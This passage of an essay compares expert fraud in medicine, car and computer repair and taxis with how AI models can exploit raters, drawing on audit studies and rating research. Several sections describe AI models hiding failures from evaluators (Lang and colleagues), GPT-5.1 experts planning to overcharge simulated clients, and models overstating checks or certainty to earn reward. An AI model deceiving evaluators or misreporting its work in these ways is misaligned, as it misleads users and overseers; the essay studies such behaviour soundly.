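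Xu and colleagues also find that clients can be worse off in a market with more honest experts, because clients become more willing to accept whatever an expert recommends. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to treat clients' trust as a sign of good service.

### Five levels of detectability

In the simple model, the client either finds out about a failure or doesn't. In practice, it also matters who else could find out and how. The table below sorts failures by what it takes to detect them. Many of its illustrative examples could as easily be sincere errors as exploitation.

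| Who can detect it, and when | Doctor | Lawyer | Financial adviser | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client, at once | Ignores the patient's question | Gets the client's name wrong in a contract | Doesn't return calls | Replies in the wrong language |
| The client, later, from the outcome | Prescribes a treatment that doesn't stop the pain | Misses a deadline, so the court rejects the claim | Recommends a tax plan that leads to a fine | Writes code that crashes when the user runs it |
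| Only another expert | Removes a healthy appendix | Leaves out a clause that nobody has needed yet | Picks a fund with needlessly high fees | Leaves out a drug interaction |
| Only someone with statistics on many clients | Performs more caesareans when they pay better | Settles hundreds of cases slightly too cheaply | Steers clients toward funds that pay more commission | Gives answers as certain when one in five is wrong |
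| Nobody, with present knowledge | Prescribes a standard drug with an undiscovered harm | No clear example | Recommends investments with a risk that nobody has recognized | Proposes a way to control future AI with a flaw that no specialist can find |

The lawyer's last cell is empty because we judge legal work largely by what other lawyers know. If no lawyer could recognize something as a mistake, it is hard to call it one.

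Removing a healthy appendix leaves the patient feeling as well as if the operation had been necessary. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* makes the same point about new brake shoes, which work just as well if the old ones had plenty of wear left. A second surgeon or mechanic could spot the mistake, but only if somebody asked one.

Sometimes even a second opinion can't reveal overtreatment. A caesarean may be a reasonable choice for each mother, and yet a hospital may perform too many. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite research showing that the frequency of caesareans responds to what insurers pay for them. They also mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors and their families may need less surgery than other people, so the gap isn't necessarily all overtreatment. But no patient could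 have discovered the gap from their own operation.

In the worked example, an honest expert bills half her clients for the large service, while an expert who always overcharges bills all of them for it. An honest expert would send ten large bills in a row only about once in a thousand times, so an inspector who saw ten such bills would have evidence of overcharging that no client could get from a single bill. The inspector would also need to check that the expert doesn't specialize in difficult cases, since a good heart surgeon may have very few patients with minor problems.

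How easily a failure can be detected depends on who is looking and when. A business owner can't see that a contract is missing a clause until a dispute arises. A patient would discover some of a doctor's failures after taking the pills, but a rater never takes them and would need another expert to find those failures.

Human experience is least useful for failures that nobody can detect. A doctor can't knowingly profit from a harm that medicine hasn't discovered, so nearly all the human cases are sincere errors. Doctors bled feverish patients for centuries and mostly believed it worked. But training can reward a model for an error that nobody knows about, and the history of dishonest professionals offers little guidance on that kind of exploitation.

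### What an approval rating rewards

Suppose clients give a thumbs-up whenever their problem seems solved, and each thumbs-up earns an expert more work or a model more reward. In the worked example, every client approves whether the expert is honest, overcharges, or always provides the large service. Ratings therefore discourage undertreatment but not overcharging or overtreatment.

Once experts can make mistakes, ratings start to favor overtreatment. Suppose that a diagnosis is right only 90% of the time, whichever problem the client has:

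| What the expert does | Clients who approve | Average cost of the service | Average benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows her diagnosis | 95% | 4 | 5.5 |
| Always provides the large service | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| Always provides the small service | 50% | 2 | 3 |

The honest expert disappoints the 5% of clients whose major problem she took for a minor one. An expert who gives everyone the large service disappoints nobody and gets a perfect rating, although her work produces less benefit for its cost. Asking clients to take the bill into account doesn't solve this, because they would mark down a bill for 8, which an honest expert has to charge almost everyone with a major problem.

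These figures assume that clients wait to see whether the treatment worked before rating the expert, which encourages overtreatment. If they rate the expert before they know, the small service can look as good as the large one, and it costs the least to provide, which leaves room for undertreatment. The client in the model is satisfied in three cases out of four, but a lay rater, who scores confident, well-written advice before anyone has used it, could be satisfied in all four.

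*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes a similar problem mathematically. In its examples, an AI model installs software while a human evaluator sees only a log, and the model can hide error messages. If the evaluator is too trusting when the log doesn't show whether an installation worked, training rewards the model for hiding its failures. If she is too suspicious, training rewards it for producing a long, detailed log that she would rather not read, even though the installation would have worked just as well without it.

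Write G for how good the work really is and G_obs for how good it looks to the evaluator. When G_obs is higher, she overestimates the work by G_obs − G, and when G is higher, she underestimates it by G − G_obs. Lang and colleagues compare the behavior that looks best to her with the behavior that is really best, and define two ways in which the first can be worse:

- *Deceptive inflation* makes her overestimate the work more, and looks better to her as a result.
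- *Overjustification* makes her underestimate the work less, but the work itself is worse.

They prove that if no behavior is both the best and the best-looking, then training that follows her ratings perfectly must produce at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Their everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole hour with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

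A better statistical method can't always fix this. Lang and colleagues show that even if the training procedure included an exact account of the evaluator's beliefs, her choices might not contain enough information to determine what she wants. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the model switched off the error messages, so her ratings can't show that she dislikes having them switched off. The overcharged client has the same difficulty with his payoff of 2. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behavior, while training that accounted for what the evaluator could see found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The evaluators were simulated and the models had only a few actions to choose from, so this work shows that the incentives exist but not how strong they are in a commercial model.

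### An expert that sends no bill

A model doesn't charge for its answers, so it has no exact counterpart to overcharging. The company that runs the model often does charge, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes how major providers bill software developers for reasoning text that the developers never see in full. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) and *Token Inflation* (2026) show that a dishonest provider could overstate the amount of text without users being able to tell. But this would be ordinary overcharging by a company, whatever the quality of the answers.

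All three failures apply literally when an AI model sells a service and sets the price. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play both experts and clients, with the same costs and values as in the 2011 experiment. In one-round markets without liability or verifiability, experts given no objective always intended to provide the small service and charge for the large one. Instructing them to maximize the combined payoff of expert and client almost eliminated this.

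Over 16 rounds, the AI clients learned to look for low prices but not to ask what the expert stood to gain. In markets where they could recognize individual experts, and the experts were instructed to maximize their own payoff, the clients earned about $55 in total, compared with the $102 they would have made by staying out of the market. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tested AI experts with human clients, who were warier. Without liability, they were generally less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one.

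These experiments show that a model can find the exploitative strategy, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do for a real patient. Erlei and Meub's instructions called the parties "Player A" and "Player B" and told each model to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy. Many honest people bluff in poker, so a model that exploits the other player in a game might not exploit a patient.

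For ordinary answers, the closest counterpart of overtreatment is unnecessary length. A user who needs two sentences and gets ten paragraphs wastes time reading the rest. She can see how long the answer is, just as a car owner can see the new engine, but if she doesn't know the subject, she can't tell how much of it she needed. Unnecessary length is bad writing, but it counts as exploitation only if raters score long answers higher because they look thorough.

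A mechanic who can bill for a new engine without fitting one won't fit it, because engines are expensive. Models lack this reason for restraint, since writing another paragraph doesn't lower a model's reward in training unless the developers penalize length. Overtreatment may therefore be a bigger problem with models than the economics of garages would suggest, even where models can also overstate their work.

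Overcharging corresponds most closely to overstating effort. Suppose a model says it has checked a contract against the latest regulations when it has only compared the contract with what it learned in training. If the contract is fine, the client gets the same contract either way, just as an overcharged client still gets a working repair, and the model gets credit for a check it never made. But if the claim persuades her not to show the contract to a lawyer, she also loses her best chance of finding a mistake.

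Overstated certainty fits this classification less closely. A doctor who says "definitely" when she means "probably" hasn't billed for anything extra, and her advice may well turn out to be right. The client can't tell from one correct answer whether her confidence was justified, but someone who could check a hundred answers given with the same confidence could count how many were wrong.

The economic model is also little help in understanding an expert that doesn't know the answer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out differences in experts' ability and the effort they put into a diagnosis, because those problems also occur in other markets. Their expert always knows what the client needs and decides whether to provide it. The table of payoffs can therefore help explain why an AI model exploits its raters, but not how often it makes sincere errors.

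## Measuring exploitation that clients do not notice

A payoff table shows what an expert could gain from a client's ignorance, but not how many experts exploit it. Counting complaints doesn't give that number either, because a client who never notices that a filling was unnecessary won't complain about it. Researchers instead send experts cases that the researchers already understand, change what the expert believes about the client or the bill, or search the records of many clients at once.

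### Sending a case with a known answer

An *audit study* is a test in which researchers send experts a case whose right answer they already know. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, ran one in the Swiss canton of Zurich, and published the final version in 2020. It worked like this:

1. They looked for a patient with a dental problem too small to treat. After more than 6,000 emails and an online advertisement, they chose a man in his twenties with a shallow patch of decay that had not got through the enamel.
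2. They established the right answer. Four dentists examined him independently and all said that he needed no filling. Under the Swiss treatment guidelines, he only had to brush well and have the spot checked in a year.
3. They made the visits alike. The man learned a script, practiced it on five other dentists, and carried the same x-ray everywhere.
4. They drew 180 dentists at random from the 865 in the canton, and he visited them all during 2016.
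5. They counted every recommendation of at least one filling as overtreatment.

Fifty of the 180 dentists (27.8%) recommended a filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. A real patient would have paid, felt nothing wrong afterward, and perhaps given the dentist a good review.

How far might the figure be off? If p is the share of dentists who recommended a filling and n is the number of visits, the usual 95% margin of error is

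1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.278 × 0.722/180) ≈ 0.065

so the rate for the whole canton probably lies between about 21% and 34%. Halving the margin would take four times as many visits, or 720. This range only allows for luck in which dentists he happened to visit. All 180 visits involved one man's teeth, and a patient with a less clear x-ray might have had a very different result.

Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. If an expert makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 cases, it takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No patient could observe that many cases, but it is easy to send a question to an AI model 3,000 times.

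### Dishonesty or honest disagreement?

The four reference dentists told Gottschalk and colleagues that the diagnosis took almost no effort and left hardly any room for error. Their agreement that the man needed no filling is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if 28% of dentists sincerely believed he needed one, four dentists picked at random would all say no 27% of the time (0.722⁴). The guidelines are better evidence, and so is a second x-ray taken after the study, which showed that the decay had not advanced.

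The recommendations also varied too much to be explained by honest disagreement about one spot of decay. Dentists proposed between one and six fillings, and together they picked out 13 different teeth. The man also had two even smaller spots and a harmless shadow under an old filling, so cautious dentists might have chosen different teeth, but these would hardly account for 13. Some of the dentists must have been careless, dishonest or both.

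Money seems to have influenced the recommendations. Dentists who recommended a filling could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. A dentist with more free appointments has more to gain from an unnecessary filling. But patients may also avoid bad dentists, leaving them with more free appointments, and Gottschalk and colleagues can't rule this out.

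The researchers also varied the patient's clothes. When he asked only for a check-up, 17 of 45 dentists recommended a filling if he was cheaply dressed, and 9 of 45 if he wore an expensive suit and watch. If the dentists were merely misreading the x-ray, his clothes should have made no difference. But the numbers are small. If clothes had no effect, the raw counts would still differ this much about one time in sixteen, or about one in fifty by the researchers' own model, which allows for differences between practices. One of the reference dentists also suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that dentists may treat a poorer patient early because they doubt he will come back.

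We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the 50 dentists were lying. That number matters for choosing a remedy, but a patient deciding whether to get a second opinion only needs to know how often dentists recommend unnecessary fillings.

Ethics also limits what an audit can measure. Gottschalk and colleagues could not study undertreatment, because they would have had to leave a sick person without treatment. Leaving a car unrepaired doesn't raise this problem, so the economist Schneider took a car with prearranged defects, including a loose battery cable and a missing tail light, to garages for 91 undercover inspections. In a 2017 survey of such experiments, Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics missed at least one defect in about 80% of visits and made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, instead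 say that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Both figures for unnecessary repairs may be right, since the first is a share of visits and the second a share of repairs, but they shouldn't be used interchangeably.

A mechanic has no obvious gain from overlooking a loose cable that he could have charged for tightening, so the missed defects are probably mostly carelessness. The unnecessary repairs could be carelessness or exploitation. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) point out in *What Drives Taxi Drivers* that Schneider himself admitted he could not rule out incompetence. They looked for a trade in which incompetence would hardly matter and chose taxis.

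### Changing how much the client seems to know

An incompetent expert makes mistakes with everyone, while an exploitative one has reason to choose clients who won't notice. So researchers can present the same case twice, change only how much the client appears to know, and compare the results.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports a taxi experiment in Athens in which five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. They worked in groups of three, leaving the same taxi stand for the same destination within minutes of each other. The first passenger named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same thing as the second, but in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either. Each carried a hidden GPS logger so the researchers could work out the correct fare for the route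 the driver took.

Drivers took both passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long, on average, as the local's. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers overcharged apparent foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%. An inflated bill cost the passenger about €3, while the detours added less than €1 on average. Drivers seem to have cheated mainly in whichever way the passenger was least likely to notice, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

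Drivers still charged 77% of the foreigners correctly, although they would probably never see them again and could keep any overcharge.

An early version of the study, based on 174 rides, also reported that passengers who looked rich seemed to suffer more fraud. The published version, *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), used twice as many rides and found no effect of apparent income. This is a reason to be cautious about the Swiss result on the patient's suit, which rests on 90 visits.

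The comparison can also mislead researchers about what the expert is responding to. Some drivers may have been more willing to cheat a foreigner, regardless of what he knew about fares. And the method cannot detect experts who exploit everyone equally. The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three rides, so if all three drivers took the same long route, the data would show no detour.

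Computer repair adds a complication because customers often arrive with their own theory of what is wrong. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and loosened the memory modules, so that the machines beeped and would not start. The repair is to push the modules back in. They emailed 119 shops in five German cities and varied one message between shops. The assistants who dropped off the laptops didn't know which message a shop had received.

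| What the customer wrote | Average bill |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | €38 |
| Thinks it is the memory (correct, but vague) | €45 |
| Thinks it is the main board (wrong) | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The small differences between €38, €45 and €47 could easily be due to chance. The much higher bills when the customer gave a wrong diagnosis or a high price limit are harder to justify. When the researchers later asked 30 repair shops, 28 said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said a customer's wrong guess would not, or probably would not, make the repair take longer. Shops also claimed to have done irrelevant work on 22% of the laptops that came with a wrong diagnosis or a high limit, compared with 7% of the others.

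Partial knowledge didn't help the client here, although John Wentworth expected it would. A customer who looks up the beeps online finds two possible causes and can't tell which is right. She saves nothing by mentioning the correct one and pays a lot more if she mentions the wrong one. The shop learns from a wrong guess that she can't diagnose the fault and already expects an expensive repair. But this applies only to telling the shop, and she could instead keep her theory to herself and use it to check the bill.

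The Swiss patient had no more success when he told dentists, on half his visits, that he had uploaded his x-ray to an advice website and was waiting for a reply. Dentists recommended fillings on 27% of those visits and 29% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have sincerely believed the fillings were needed, or they may have been confident that they could explain away the website's advice. We can't tell which from this comparison, and a finding of no difference is generally much harder to interpret than the gap between Greek and English speakers.

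In a second round, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the laptops to the 58 shops in Berlin with at least three online reviews. Shops rated below the median charged €60 on average, and shops rated above it charged €43. Reviewers wrote mostly about friendliness and whether the repair worked, and less about price. Their ratings still partly predicted overcharging that they probably could not see, apparently because shops that are rude or incompetent also tend to cheat.

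That helps someone choose a repair shop, but it doesn't make ratings a measure of hidden exploitation. In reviews that Yelp had marked as less trustworthy, the link was reversed, and more expensive shops got more praise. The link also depends on unfriendliness and dishonesty going together. They may do so among shopkeepers, but there is less reason to expect this among AI models, because RLHF rewards a model for being agreeable whether or not it is accurate.

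### Changing who pays

Researchers can also keep the client's apparent knowledge the same and change what the expert stands to gain. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) did this in Austria in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, again with computers that had a faulty memory module. Some customers told the shop that they needed a bill, and others said that they needed one for their insurance. Mentioning insurance raised the average repair bill from €70 to €129.

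An insured customer may prefer a more thorough job, so a bigger bill isn't necessarily exploitation. The researchers therefore had their university's IT department open the computers afterwards and compare the work with the bill. About a third of the extra cost was for parts that the computers didn't need, which shops fitted only for insured customers. The other two-thirds, about €40, was for roughly half an hour of extra billed time on a job that takes 10 to 15 minutes. The inspection can't rule out that some mechanics spent the extra half hour looking for other faults, but Kerschbamer and Sutter consider this unlikely.

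In a hospital experiment in China, which Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe, the economist Lu varied whether patients were insured. Lu also varied whether they would buy their drugs at the hospital, which earned the doctor a share of the price, or somewhere else. When the doctor earned a share, prescriptions for insured patients cost 43% more than those for uninsured patients. When the doctor earned nothing, insurance made no difference. If the doctors had just been giving patients the best treatment they could afford, they should have prescribed the better drugs to insured patients in both cases.

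This is the most convincing way to connect bad advice with a motive, but it requires a payment that researchers can switch on and off, and it shows only how experts respond to that payment. In a similar experiment with 400 Athens taxi rides, passengers who said that their employer would pay were about 17% more likely to get an inflated bill, but their detours were not longer than other passengers'. Researchers who measured only detours would have concluded that who paid made no difference.

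### Searching the records of many clients

An audit usually involves only one visit to each expert, so we can't tell whether 28% of Zurich's dentists would always have recommended a filling for this man or whether every dentist would have done so 28% of the time. Patients could avoid a dishonest minority if somebody identified it, but changing dentists wouldn't help if they were all alike.

Records from many clients can reveal exploitation that a single client would have trouble noticing. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, studied taxi detours in New York and found that drivers take detours either almost always or almost never. A passenger on one ride would have trouble telling a detour from a sensible way around traffic, but traffic becomes a less plausible explanation when a driver takes detours over hundreds of rides.

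Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, is a disturbing example of what individual clients can miss. His patients liked and trusted him. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering 15 of them, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had killed at least 215 people since the 1970s, most of them elderly women. He usually injected them with diamorphine, a strong opioid painkiller, and then certified a natural death. The murders show that a professional's good reputation can be weak evidence of how he treats his clients, though they are not a clear case of exploitation because it isn't clear what he gained from most of them.

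Each family saw only one old woman die, which was sad but not suspicious. A doctor from a neighboring practice, who countersigned Shipman's cremation forms, noticed how many there were and alerted the coroner in March 1998. The police found nothing wrong, and Shipman killed three more people before he was caught because he had clumsily forged the will of a woman whose daughter was a lawyer.

Could routine statistics have exposed him sooner? One way to monitor a doctor is to keep a running score. Suppose that O patients die in a year when we would expect E deaths among people of their age and sex. To test whether patients are dying at twice the expected rate, add

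O × ln 2 − E

to the score each year, and investigate if the total passes a limit. In an ordinary year with 10 expected deaths and 10 actual ones, the score falls by 3.1. If 16 patients die, it rises by 1.1.

A limit of 4.6 gives an ordinary doctor at most about a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm. A doctor with 16 deaths a year would pass the limit in the fifth year, after 30 more deaths than expected. But in a country with 30,000 family doctors, a 1% chance could mean up to 300 false alarms. Raising the limit to 9.2 would cut these to about three, but the same doctor would then go undetected until the ninth year, after 54 extra deaths.

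In 2003, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied a test of this kind to Shipman's records. The test would have flagged him in either 1985 or 1997, depending on which data they used and which doctors they compared him with. Stopping him in 1985 would have saved most of his victims, compared with very few in 1997.

The arithmetic above also makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that ordinary doctors' death rates differ only by chance. Some doctors have far more dying patients than others. In 2004, Mohammed and colleagues investigated two doctors whose high death rates had emerged during the Shipman inquiry, and found that the number of their patients living in nursing homes credibly explained the rates. An alarm should therefore start a discreet investigation and not be treated as proof of wrongdoing, since it would be especially unfair to accuse a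 doctor who takes good care of the dying.

AI companies have far more conversations to search than a health authority has deaths to review. But a conversation seldom includes what happened to the user afterwards, and without outcomes the companies have nothing to use in place of O.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on who could detect the failure. The table follows the five levels of detectability, with two rows for failures that only another expert could recognize.

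| Who could detect the failure | What to use | What it requires | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client, at once | Complaints and ratings | Clients who bother to respond | Fake reviews, and unhappy clients who leave without a word |
| The client, later | A follow-up once the result is in | A way to reach the client again | Problems that went away by themselves |
| Only another expert | An audit study | A case with an agreed answer | One case standing in for all the others |
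| Only another expert, when motive matters | The same case with a different client or payer | Two versions that differ in one respect | Experts who exploit everyone equally |
| Only someone with statistics on many clients | Each expert's record against an expected rate | Many outcomes and a fair comparison | Experts whose clients are unusual |
| Nobody, with present knowledge | None of these methods | Knowledge that nobody has yet | Taking the lack of complaints as a sign of safety |

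If the budget allows only one method, an audit is usually the best first choice. It gives a failure rate that decision-makers can use immediately, and researchers can add a second version of the case later if they need to know the motive. Statistical monitoring makes more sense when the records already exist and the harm is serious enough to justify investigating innocent people. Later sections use undercover clients in finance, comparisons between patients who are doctors and other patients, and planted errors in tests of AI models.

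All these methods need a right answer or a benchmark. Gottschalk and colleagues used four dentists and a national guideline. The taxi researchers used the shortest of three rides, and the laptop researchers knew what the fault was because they had put it there themselves. Spiegelhalter needed to know how many of Shipman's patients would have been expected to die. A mistake in the benchmark makes the measurement wrong, and if the whole profession shares the mistake, an audit will count the experts who make it as correct.

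Comparing two versions of the same case partly solves this problem. Suppose a company asks its model about verapamil and Paxlovid twice, once in the words of a worried patient and once in the words of a pharmacist, and only the answer to the pharmacist includes a warning about taking them together. Anyone can see that the patient was told less, but only someone who knows the drugs can judge whether the patient needed the warning.

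## Reading the evidence from patients and doctors

Medicine has many people who can make that judgment, and written guidelines on what care a patient should receive. Researchers can therefore compare patients' opinions with *technical quality*, how good the work is by expert standards, apart from how the client experienced it. They have done so many times, with results that seem to contradict each other.

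### What nine out of ten means

In *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006) studied 236 members of two American health plans, all aged 65 or over and at risk of declining health. They checked 13 months of each patient's care against 207 standards for 22 conditions, such as pneumonia, heart disease and urinary incontinence. They also asked the patients to rate their care from 0 to 10. According to RAND (2006), the research organization where several of the researchers worked, patients rated their care 9 on average, although they had received the recommended care only 55% of the time.

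The contrast between these two numbers is only weak evidence that patients judge badly, because nobody knows what rating 55% deserves. If most doctors do about as badly, a doctor who is also kind and punctual might deserve a 9. The differences between patients are more informative. Patients whose doctors communicated well gave higher ratings, but Chang and colleagues found no significant link between ratings and technical quality. In a sample of 236, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one.

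When doctors fail to provide recommended care, they have usually left something out. If a doctor never asks about incontinence or forgets a test, the patient sees nothing go wrong. The man who took verapamil likewise saw nothing wrong when he read an answer with no warning.

Patients don't seem to notice unnecessary care either. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings Among Patient Panels*, looked at eight services that rarely help patients, such as early scans for ordinary back pain and prostate tests for men over 75. They sorted 100,743 American primary care clinicians into ten groups by how much of this care their patients received. On a 10-point scale, the average ratings of any two groups differed by at most 0.06 points, whether patients were rating their care overall, their doctor, or how soon they could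 get an appointment. Only ratings of time in the waiting room differed more, and they were 0.45 points worse in the group that received the most of this care than in the group that received the least.

This is reassuring for anyone who worries that doctors can get good ratings by ordering needless scans. But it also means that ratings can't be used to identify the doctors who order them. This fits the economists' worked example, in which clients can't tell that they were overtreated.

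### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

The most alarming result comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). In a national survey, American adults answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated and rated their care from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues divided 51,946 people into four groups by satisfaction and adjusted for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care. In the following year, care for the most satisfied group cost 8.8% more than care for the least satisfied. They also tracked deaths among 36,428 of these people for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied (margin of error 5% to 53%).

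Some patients may ask for tests and drugs they don't need. A doctor who agrees pleases the patient but exposes them to side effects and further treatment.

Seriously ill people may rely more on their doctors, appreciate them more, and also die sooner. Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied. When they left out 5,754 people in poor health or with several chronic diseases, the extra risk of death among the most satisfied rose to 44%.

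In a letter to the journal, *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several reasons why the study's methods might have produced the result. Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, objected that the effect was implausibly large, since it made a good experience with a doctor look more dangerous than a major chronic disease. He had worked with Chang on the 2006 study, so he was not naive about ratings. He also pointed out that over half of the most satisfied patients had become less satisfied a year later, while most of the deaths came more than two years after the survey.

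In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the same data. They separated deaths that good care might have prevented from those it could not have prevented, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer.

| Most satisfied patients compared with least satisfied | Extra risk of death |
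|---|---|
| All deaths | 26% |
| All deaths, leaving out the sickest patients | 44% |
| Deaths that care could not have prevented | 26% |
| Deaths that care might have prevented | 23%, possibly chance |
| Patients who stayed in the same group for a year | 9%, possibly chance |

The extra risk was not higher among the deaths that medicine can influence, as we would expect it to be if pleasing but harmful treatment were killing people. Xu, Buta and colleagues also examined the survey questions one at a time and found a clear link with death for only one, which asked whether the doctor always spent enough time with the patient. That link may exist because doctors spend more time with people who are dying.

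The reanalysis isn't decisive either. Only about 270 of the deaths were preventable, so the 23% figure is very imprecise. An unnecessary operation can also kill someone whose disease was incurable. But the original study is poor evidence that pleasant doctors are dangerous, because it compared each patient's rating with whether that same patient died, and anything unusual about the patient could have affected both. Sanghavi and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the ratings and the treatment records from almost entirely separate samples of each doctor's patients.

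### Where ratings do track quality

Some studies find that patients judge doctors rather well. In *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, Lu and Rui compared the online ratings of heart surgeons in Florida with the outcomes of their bypass patients in 2013. They focused on patients who arrived through the emergency department, because well-regarded surgeons might otherwise attract healthier or sicker patients than their colleagues. Patients of surgeons rated below four stars died in the hospital at significantly higher rates than patients of surgeons with four stars or more.

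Surgeons without any ratings were also in the better group. So a low rating was a useful warning, but a high rating gave patients little reason to choose a surgeon over one with no ratings.

Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, matched Yelp ratings of more than 30,000 doctors with records from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. Higher-rated doctors had better professional credentials, and those in primary care followed screening guidelines more closely. Their patients also had fewer hospital admissions that good care could have prevented. In a later study, which they summarize in *How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection*, Chen and Lee likewise conclude that ratings are a useful sign of clinical quality.

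This is surprising given what reviewers write about. Chen asked people to read 1,500 of the reviews, and they found information about service, such as friendliness, in 81% and about clinical matters in only 44%. Chen acknowledges that healthier or better-organized patients may choose highly rated doctors, which would improve those doctors' results. But that is a less convincing explanation for the doctors' own credentials.

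Ratings can also change how doctors work. In 2012 the University of Utah's health system began to publish patients' ratings of any doctor who had received at least 30 ratings in the past year. Eyring (2020), in *Disclosing Physician Ratings*, compared these doctors with colleagues who had too few ratings to be published. Publication led doctors to spend about 25% more time with each patient. Their ratings improved, and their performance on objective quality measures that the health system did not publish improved by about 37%.

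Some doctors handed clerical work to others, and some put timers and lights outside examination rooms so they would know when a patient was waiting. They had an incentive to do this because publishing the ratings sent more patients to higher-rated doctors and raised those doctors' pay by about 12%.

Publishing the ratings also made later ones less useful. Once patients could see earlier ratings, they tended to give similar ones, and their ratings responded less to changes in the quality of care. Doctors also performed best shortly before and after publication began, apparently to earn good early ratings that later patients would copy. Companies that collect ratings of AI answers could avoid this copying by not showing raters each other's scores.

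These studies are consistent with the wider literature. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reviewed the research and concluded that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and closer adherence to recommended care. RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) says that dozens of studies found either a positive link between patient experience and clinical quality or no link.

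### Why both sets of results can be right

One difference between the studies is what the patient or family could see. If a patient dies in the hospital after a bypass, the family knows at once and knows who operated. Lu and Rui themselves stress that outcomes are unusually visible in heart surgery. (Visibility isn't always enough, as Harold Shipman's case shows.)

A family doctor's failures are often much harder to see. In Norway, when a family doctor retires or moves away, a computer randomly assigns the patients to other local doctors with space. Ginja, Riise and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Doctor Matter?*, used these reassignments to estimate how well each doctor kept patients over 55 alive for the next two years. The estimates did not correlate significantly with ratings on a public website, but patients still moved toward highly rated doctors.

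The better doctors seem to have saved lives mainly by catching cancer early. A patient whose doctor overlooks the first signs of bowel cancer leaves the office reassured. If another doctor finds the cancer a year later, the patient may never learn that the first doctor could have found it.

We shouldn't read too much into the missing correlation. The study's figures work out at about 45 reassigned patients per doctor, of whom one or two died, so chance must account for much of the difference between doctors' records, which would hide a real link with ratings. The size of the doctors' effect is also doubtful. In the discussion-paper version, moving from a middling doctor to a fairly good one cuts the risk of death by 4.9 percentage points, which can't be right on average when only 3.1% of the patients died.

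Few patients know the screening guidelines, so visibility doesn't explain the Yelp results. Eyring's explanation is that the same input can raise both ratings and quality. A doctor who spends more time with a patient seems more caring and is more likely to make the right diagnosis. When the same effort improves both, rewarding one part of a job needn't draw effort away from the rest, which is economists' usual worry.

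A simple model shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that a doctor's rating is the time she gives each patient plus her charm, and that technical quality is the same time plus a skill that patients can't see. Assume that time, charm and skill are unrelated, and that doctors vary equally in charm and skill. If v is the variance in time divided by the variance in charm, then

correlation between ratings and quality = v / (v + 1)

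If doctors vary as much in time as in charm, v is 1 and the correlation is 0.5, which would make ratings quite useful. If v is 0.1, the correlation is only 0.09. If every doctor gives every patient ten minutes, the correlation is zero. The patients are equally perceptive in all three cases, so we can't use a study of one clinic to judge how far to trust ratings in another.

The model also shows that rewarding ratings is safe when doctors respond by giving patients more time, which improves care, but not when they respond by smiling more, which only improves their scores. Chen found a less welcome response on Yelp. After doctors received their first rating, their existing patients had slightly more laboratory tests and scans, although not significantly more opioid prescriptions.

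| What researchers compared with ratings | Could patients see it? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended care for older people (Chang and colleagues) | Mostly not | No significant link |
| Unnecessary tests and treatments (Sanghavi and colleagues) | Yes, but not that they were unnecessary | Almost no link |
| Deaths among a family doctor's new patients (Ginja and colleagues) | Yes, but rarely the doctor's part in them | No significant link |
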